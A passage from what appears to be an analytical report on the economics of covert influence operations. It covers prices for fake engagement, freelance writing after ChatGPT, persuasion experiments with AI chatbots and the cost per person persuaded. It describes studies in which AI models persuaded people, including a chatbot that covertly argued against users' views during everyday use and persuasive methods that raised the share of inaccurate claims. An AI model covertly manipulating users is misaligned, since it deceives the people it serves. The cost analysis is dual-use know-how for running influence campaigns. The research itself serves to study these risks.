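| 2021 | €279 | 1,385 | 13,859 | 93,009 | 5,808 shares | 409 | 20.1 cents |
| 2022 | €168 | 1,225 | 6,560 | 15,785 | 3,739 shares | 163 | 13.7 cents |
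| 2024 | €58 | 1,150 | 11,725 | 8,233 | 3,150 shares | 418 | 5.0 cents |
| 2025 | €252 | 17,553 | 37,814 | 27,653 | 16,025 shares | about 400 | 1.4 cents |

Units of engagement per euro are a poor guide to how prices changed between 2019, 2020 and 2025, because the researchers bought a different mix each time. By that measure, engagement cost less than half as much in 2025 as in 2019, but almost three times as much as in 2020. Views made up 96% of the units in 2020 and only 28% in 2025, and views are much cheaper than comments. Bay, Dek and colleagues (2020) found in *Social Media Manipulation 2020* that €10 bought about 91,000 views on Instagram or 1,089 comments, a ratio of about 83 to one. The choice of sellers also affected the 2019 figure. Bay and Fredheim (2019) report in *Falling Behind* that much of the money went to European sellers who charged more than the Russian ones and often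 used the same accounts.

AI should make comments cheaper, since they are the only product that contains text. The last column of the table shows the whole bill divided by the number of comments, which is the most a comment could have cost on average. That maximum fell by about 90% between 2022 and 2025, but it also falls whenever the researchers order more comments relative to everything else.

Sellers' list prices give a better starting point. In 2021 a comment cost between five and eight cents on YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, and about one cent on Instagram and VKontakte. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give only the total for 2025, without a breakdown by platform. If sellers had spread the 2025 comments evenly over these six platforms, the comments would have cost around €890 at 2021 prices, and a bill of €252 for everything would mean that prices had fallen a lot. If nearly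 all the comments were on Instagram, they would have cost about €170 at 2021 prices, and prices might not have fallen at all.

Their separate test with adverts suggests that Instagram can make up most of such totals. They paid €121 and received 17,442 comments, or 0.7 cents each. Only the Instagram orders arrived in full, and they brought far more comments than ordered, so about 88% of the comments would have been on Instagram if the orders were equal across platforms. The price of an Instagram comment had already fallen from 4.7 cents in 2019 to 0.9 cents in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

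The price of the researchers' standard basket avoids the problem of a changing mix.

| Platform | Basket in 2020 | Basket in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | €11.12 | €12.05 | +8% |
| Twitter/X | €10.44 | €12.08 | +16% |
| Facebook | €8.41 | €2.73 | −68% |
| TikTok | €2.73 | €2.36 | −14% |
| Instagram | €1.24 | €1.73 | +40% |
| All five | €33.94 | €30.95 | −9% |

Comments accounted for about nine tenths of the Facebook basket's price in 2020, so a collapse in the price of comments should be easy to see there. Facebook is the only platform where the basket's price collapsed. It was still the most expensive platform to manipulate in 2022, and its price fell more than any other platform's between then and 2024. This fits the arrival of language models, but a model can write a comment for X just as cheaply, and the X basket became more expensive.

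Facebook's own defences may explain more of the fall in prices there. Bay and colleagues found that in 2020 Facebook blocked automated comments well enough that sellers had to pay people to post them. Sellers may since have automated the work again. Some of the Russian sellers surveyed in 2024 also did not offer certain services, which made their Facebook prices look lower.

The basket series also has flaws. The 2020 figures are averages from five Russian sellers, while later rounds used medians and more sellers. Fredheim and colleagues put the YouTube basket in 2022 at about a third of its 2018 price. Later reports describe a fall and then a slight rise, which is hard to reconcile with a price of €12.05 in 2025.

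AI may have had no clear effect on prices simply because the comments being sold take so little effort to write. The comments that Bay and Fredheim bought in 2019 were phrases like "Hello!" and "Thank you!". Nobody needs a language model to write these, so the price must have covered the accounts and the work of posting. A better test would be to order comments that respond to a particular post, and to repeat the order every year. Likes could serve as the comparison group because they contain no text. In 2021 a comment cost between 10 and 45 times as much as a like, depending on the platform, and that gap should narrow if AI makes tailored comments cheaper.

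### Freelance writers after ChatGPT

Markets for lawful freelance work are much better documented than the market for influence operations. They offer a reasonable parallel for the writers that influence firms hire, because clients there also buy single articles from strangers.

Demirci and colleagues compared postings for jobs that AI could do with postings for more manual jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports their estimate that postings for writing and coding jobs combined fell 21% relative to the more manual jobs after ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a relative fall of 30% for writing alone.

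The same review reports a much smaller loss for individual freelancers. Those offering writing-related services completed 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. Job postings and completed jobs measure different things, because many postings never lead to a hire. Some writers also left the market, so those who stayed faced less competition than the fall in postings suggests. Even so, the review cites evidence that demand for writing and translation shrank faster than the number of freelancers.

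*AI and Jobs* (2023) found that translators on one large platform lost work and earnings after ChatGPT's release, while web developers gained both. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) summarises research in which top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI did no better than the rest, and perhaps worse.

Demand for freelance writing has continued to decline. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Content-writing postings fell at more than twice the rate of all postings between early 2023 and early 2025. Their share of the marketplace then dropped from 1.84% to 1.27% in one year. Video and animation grew over the same period, reaching almost 10% of postings in early 2026.

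The pattern across all 63 categories of work is looser. In 43 of them, demand moved as one would expect if people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, but not in the other 20. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both prefer to show that AI changes freelance work without destroying it. Their figures on writing are more credible because they go against that preference.

### What carries over to covert work

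Freelancers who write for influence firms have probably lost work too. Teutloff and colleagues, whose results *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* also summarises, found the steepest declines in short-term jobs, which a covert firm can most easily outsource because the writer of one article doesn't need to know about the campaign. Some covert orders may be in the freelance data. The customer linked to the suspected BlackCore operation used a freelance marketplace to buy logos, a website and apparently AI videos. This matches the shift towards visual work, but it is only one case.

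Lower prices for clients of influence firms are less certain. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, concludes that once clients and workers use the same tools, the price of the work starts to reflect the shorter working time. An influence firm can use its knowledge of the time saved to pay its subcontractors less. Its clients can't easily compare offers, so cheaper writing could reduce writers' pay without changing the price of a campaign.

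Freelance data are weak evidence about writers on a payroll. The Social Design Agency had its own creative department, and the Philippine strategists assembled teams of people they knew. Such employers may value discretion as much as speed. They may also keep their staff and give them other tasks, a change that outsiders would not see in job postings.

Ordinary public relations work offers a second parallel, since many sellers of covert campaigns come from that industry. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analysed 537,413 corporate press releases and attributed up to 24% of their text to language models by late 2024. Agencies that use AI for press releases probably also use it in their covert work. But the share of AI-written text doesn't show how many writers an agency still employs.

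The Upwork data also offer some evidence on whether AI lets one supplier take over several stages of a campaign. Chin and colleagues found that postings involving AI asked for slightly more tasks than others and combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. The fixed budgets on these postings were about 52% higher, after accounting for the type of work and the month. This could mean that one freelancer now does what several used to do, or that clients with larger projects are more likely to mention AI.

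### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published figures for comparable firms before and after AI on what influence campaigns cost, how many firms sell them or how many people those firms employ. These three figures would best show how AI has changed the trade.

| Missing figure | Closest evidence | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign fees | Two small campaigns bought in 2019 for $1,850 and $4,200, and Team Jorge's asking prices in 2022 | A later price from the same sellers for the same work |
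| Number of firms | 65 companies identified by 2020 | A later count using the same method, and any estimate of firms that nobody has exposed |
| Staff | 10 to 30 people at each of six large engagement sellers in 2021, and staff lists from a few leaks | Figures for the same firm before and after it adopted AI |

The staff numbers come from Bay and Fredheim, who followed these six sellers over several years. One seller in the 2020 round had 27 employees and claimed more than 190,000 regular customers. A business with so many customers per employee must already have automated most of its work, so AI may have few jobs left to replace there. Staff numbers from campaign firms would be more informative because those firms employ writers and analysts, whose work AI might replace.

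Even the total size of the engagement market is a guess. Fredheim and colleagues valued the 1.4 billion fake followers that TikTok removed in the second quarter of 2022 at €1.9 million or more. Only about 5% of the engagement in their own test had disappeared after four weeks. If purchased TikTok followers generally disappeared at the same rate, sales would have been around €38 million a quarter. This calculation assumes that every removed follower had been bought. Using similar reasoning, they suggest that the whole industry might be worth a billion dollars, but warn that the data are too limited for an accurate estimate.

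A researcher could fill some of these gaps cheaply by repeating Recorded Future's 2019 test, which cost about $6,000, and comparing the fees, delivery times and number of articles sent back for correction. Changes in staffing would be harder to measure, because that would probably require a leaked payroll covering both 2022 and 2024.

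## Persuasion experiments and the cost per person persuaded

A client of an influence firm wants changed minds or votes, and buys posts only as a way to get them. Cheaper text therefore helps the client only if it lowers the cost of each person persuaded:

cost per person persuaded = cost of the campaign / (people reached × share of them persuaded)

Suppose a $100,000 campaign reaches 200,000 people and persuades one in 200, or 1,000 people, at $100 each. If AI drafting cuts the campaign's cost to $77,000, as in the illustrative budget used earlier, the cost per person persuaded falls to $77. But if the AI text also attracts fewer readers and the campaign reaches only 150,000 people, it persuades 750 at about $103 each, more than the original $100.

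Leaks and takedown reports almost never reveal how many people a campaign persuaded. Experiments can measure how many people a given message persuades, and a few researchers have also estimated the cost of reaching people.

### How far a conversation with AI moves opinion

In 2024, Goldstein and colleagues found that articles written by GPT-3, an early language model, persuaded Americans nearly as well as real foreign propaganda did. Researchers have since turned from articles to conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models, which was instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers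 compared their answers with those of a control group.

The average conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points. The table shows how much different changes added. Most of the starting effects come from Hackenburg and colleagues' accepted manuscript.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.9 points | 3.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably similar in size but trained differently | 8.6 | about 3 |
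| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open-weight models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projection) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

A firm doesn't need the most advanced model to get these gains. Picking the best reply raised the effect of a small Llama model from about six points to nine, which is at least as large as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The result for personal information weakens the case for buying psychological profiling, which GoLaxy's documents describe at length.

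The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that produced more claims also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so lying doesn't seem to be what changed people's opinions.

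AI's ability to write quickly does help it persuade people within a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and with professional canvassers who earned £140 an hour. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

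Petrova (2026) reports on a study in which long conversations and customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument. If that is right, clients have little reason to pay for conversations. Opinions of candidates may be harder to move than opinions of policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

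The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the comparison with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Average agreement can rise by nine points without nine people in a hundred changing sides. To estimate a cost per vote, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) counts how many more people supported a policy after talking to a chatbot or watching a video. The two worked about equally well. In the first of two experiments, each raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about five points of this remained a month later.

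In this experiment, the chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human, though a false identity might still help a covert operator start a conversation.

Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people for conversations. They spent $199.74 on Meta adverts and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. The AI cost another five cents per conversation. If five in every hundred people stay persuaded, the cost per person is

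($3.63 + $0.05) / 0.05 = $74

Offering participants $1 reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a platform for paid surveys, reduced it to $48.

To estimate the cost of ordinary campaigning, the researchers used the price of YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip, which campaign professionals put at $50 per 1,000 views, or five cents each. People pay less attention to an advert at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts what share of the survey effect would remain. They used the lowest answer, 1%. On that assumption, an advert persuades one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

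This comparison favours chatbots because it cuts the effect of adverts by 99% and leaves the effect of chatbots unchanged, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The median expert thought 14% of the advert's effect would survive, which would lower its cost to about $7 per person persuaded. Chatbots are cheaper only if adverts keep less than about 2% of their effect. People who choose to talk to a chatbot probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start, but nobody has measured how much more.

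Newer models may narrow the gap, since they outperformed campaign videos in the survey experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

### How the estimate depends on participation

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the fourth row, the chatbot is as persuasive as before, but only a tenth as many people who see the advert go on to talk to it.

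| Assumption | Meta advert | Meta advert offering $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $74 | $53 |
| The AI costs nothing | $73 | $52 |
| The chatbot persuades twice as many people | $37 | $26 |
| A tenth as many people take part | $727 | $223 |
| Only 14% of the survey effect survives | $526 | $377 |

Making the AI free lowers the cost per person persuaded by $1. A tenfold fall in participation raises it by $653 when the advert offers no payment. The increase is smaller when participants are paid, because the campaign pays only those who take part.

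Even the original participation rate was low. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. The typical participant in the survey experiments wrote four messages. If only the 73 longer conversations had any effect, the cost per person persuaded rises from $53 to $73.

A rate of about one conversation per 100 texts may be typical. A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting to American campaigns, says the firm sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or 0.8% to 1.2% (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). These are the seller's own figures. Such campaigns operate openly, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of candidates are trying the method.

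Low participation raises the price of each vote and also limits the total number of votes. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A client should therefore usually prefer a firm with an audience to one with a better model.

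STOIC's covert campaign had a reported budget of about $2 million, so it would have had to persuade 20,000 people to match adverts at $100 per person persuaded. That seems unlikely given how little engagement investigators found.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Survey participants know that they are supposed to discuss politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for eight weeks. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used the ordinary version throughout,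 and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. Exposure would have been lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics partway through. But low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the argument because of the experiment. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the average effect, but it would still have been less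 than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the message. The covert chatbot's sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Participants whose habits gave the covert chatbot more openings encountered the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. Comm&Sense's comments of up to ten words are more like these passing mentions than like a nine-minute debate, so the large effects in surveys are weak evidence of how well that kind of product works.

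Although this attempt was restrained, participants in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment is a limited guide to commercial work. Influence firms seldom control a chatbot that people already use every day. The participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and knew they were in a study. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, but a company that trained its model to persuade might get larger ones.

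### Could testing make quality checkable?

Covert persuasion is a credence good, meaning that buyers struggle to judge its quality even after they have bought it, but experiments could let them check the quality of the messages. A client could randomly assign people to three groups, show two of them messages from different firms and the third no messages, and compare the groups' opinions afterwards. Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive a message seems is rarely a good guide to how persuasive it is, so even an experienced client would learn from the experiment.

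Such a test is affordable if the effect is large. Suppose opinion is evenly split and the client wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

*n* = 3.92 / *d*²

people, where *d* is the effect as a fraction.

| Effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 21 points (open conversation in Velez and colleagues) | 89 |
| 5 points (Chen and colleagues' survey effect after a month) | 1,570 |
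| 1 point (covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues) | 39,200 |
| 0.05 points (Chen and colleagues' assumption for real adverts) | 15.7 million |

At Prolific's price of $2.39 per conversation, testing one chatbot for a five-point effect would cost about $7,500, which a firm selling a national campaign could afford. The test would need fewer participants if they were also asked for their opinions beforehand.

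Testing could also become a specialist business. The model that picked the best replies for Hackenburg and colleagues was trained on 56,283 conversations. At the same price, collecting them would cost about $135,000, which is a lot for one small firm but not for a supplier with dozens of customers. Stigler would expect specialist firms to take over work with such a high fixed cost once demand was large enough. If an independent tester scored several sellers' messages on the same scale, buyers could also compare the sellers on price, and content would become more like a commodity.

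A client who wants petition signatures could easily choose the wrong seller by comparing how much sellers change opinions in surveys. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI talk to British adults about eight real petitions. The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign.

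Testing the message also doesn't measure delivery. A firm could show in a survey that its articles are persuasive and then publish them on a site with no readers. Testing the campaign itself would require running it in some places, leaving similar places alone and comparing the results. Open campaigns can do this. Northeastern University (2026) reports a study in which ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 American midterms by 0.25 percentage points compared with a group that received none. A covert campaign could use the same design, but the table shows that an effect as small as the one Chen and colleagues assume for adverts would be undetectable in most countries.

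The client would also need someone trustworthy to run the trial. Contractors such as the Social Design Agency have reason to inflate their results, and a seller that tests itself can choose to report only the trials that went well. An outside tester would need to know which accounts the seller controlled, what they posted and where. An investigator would want the same records, so the seller would have to trust the tester not to expose it.
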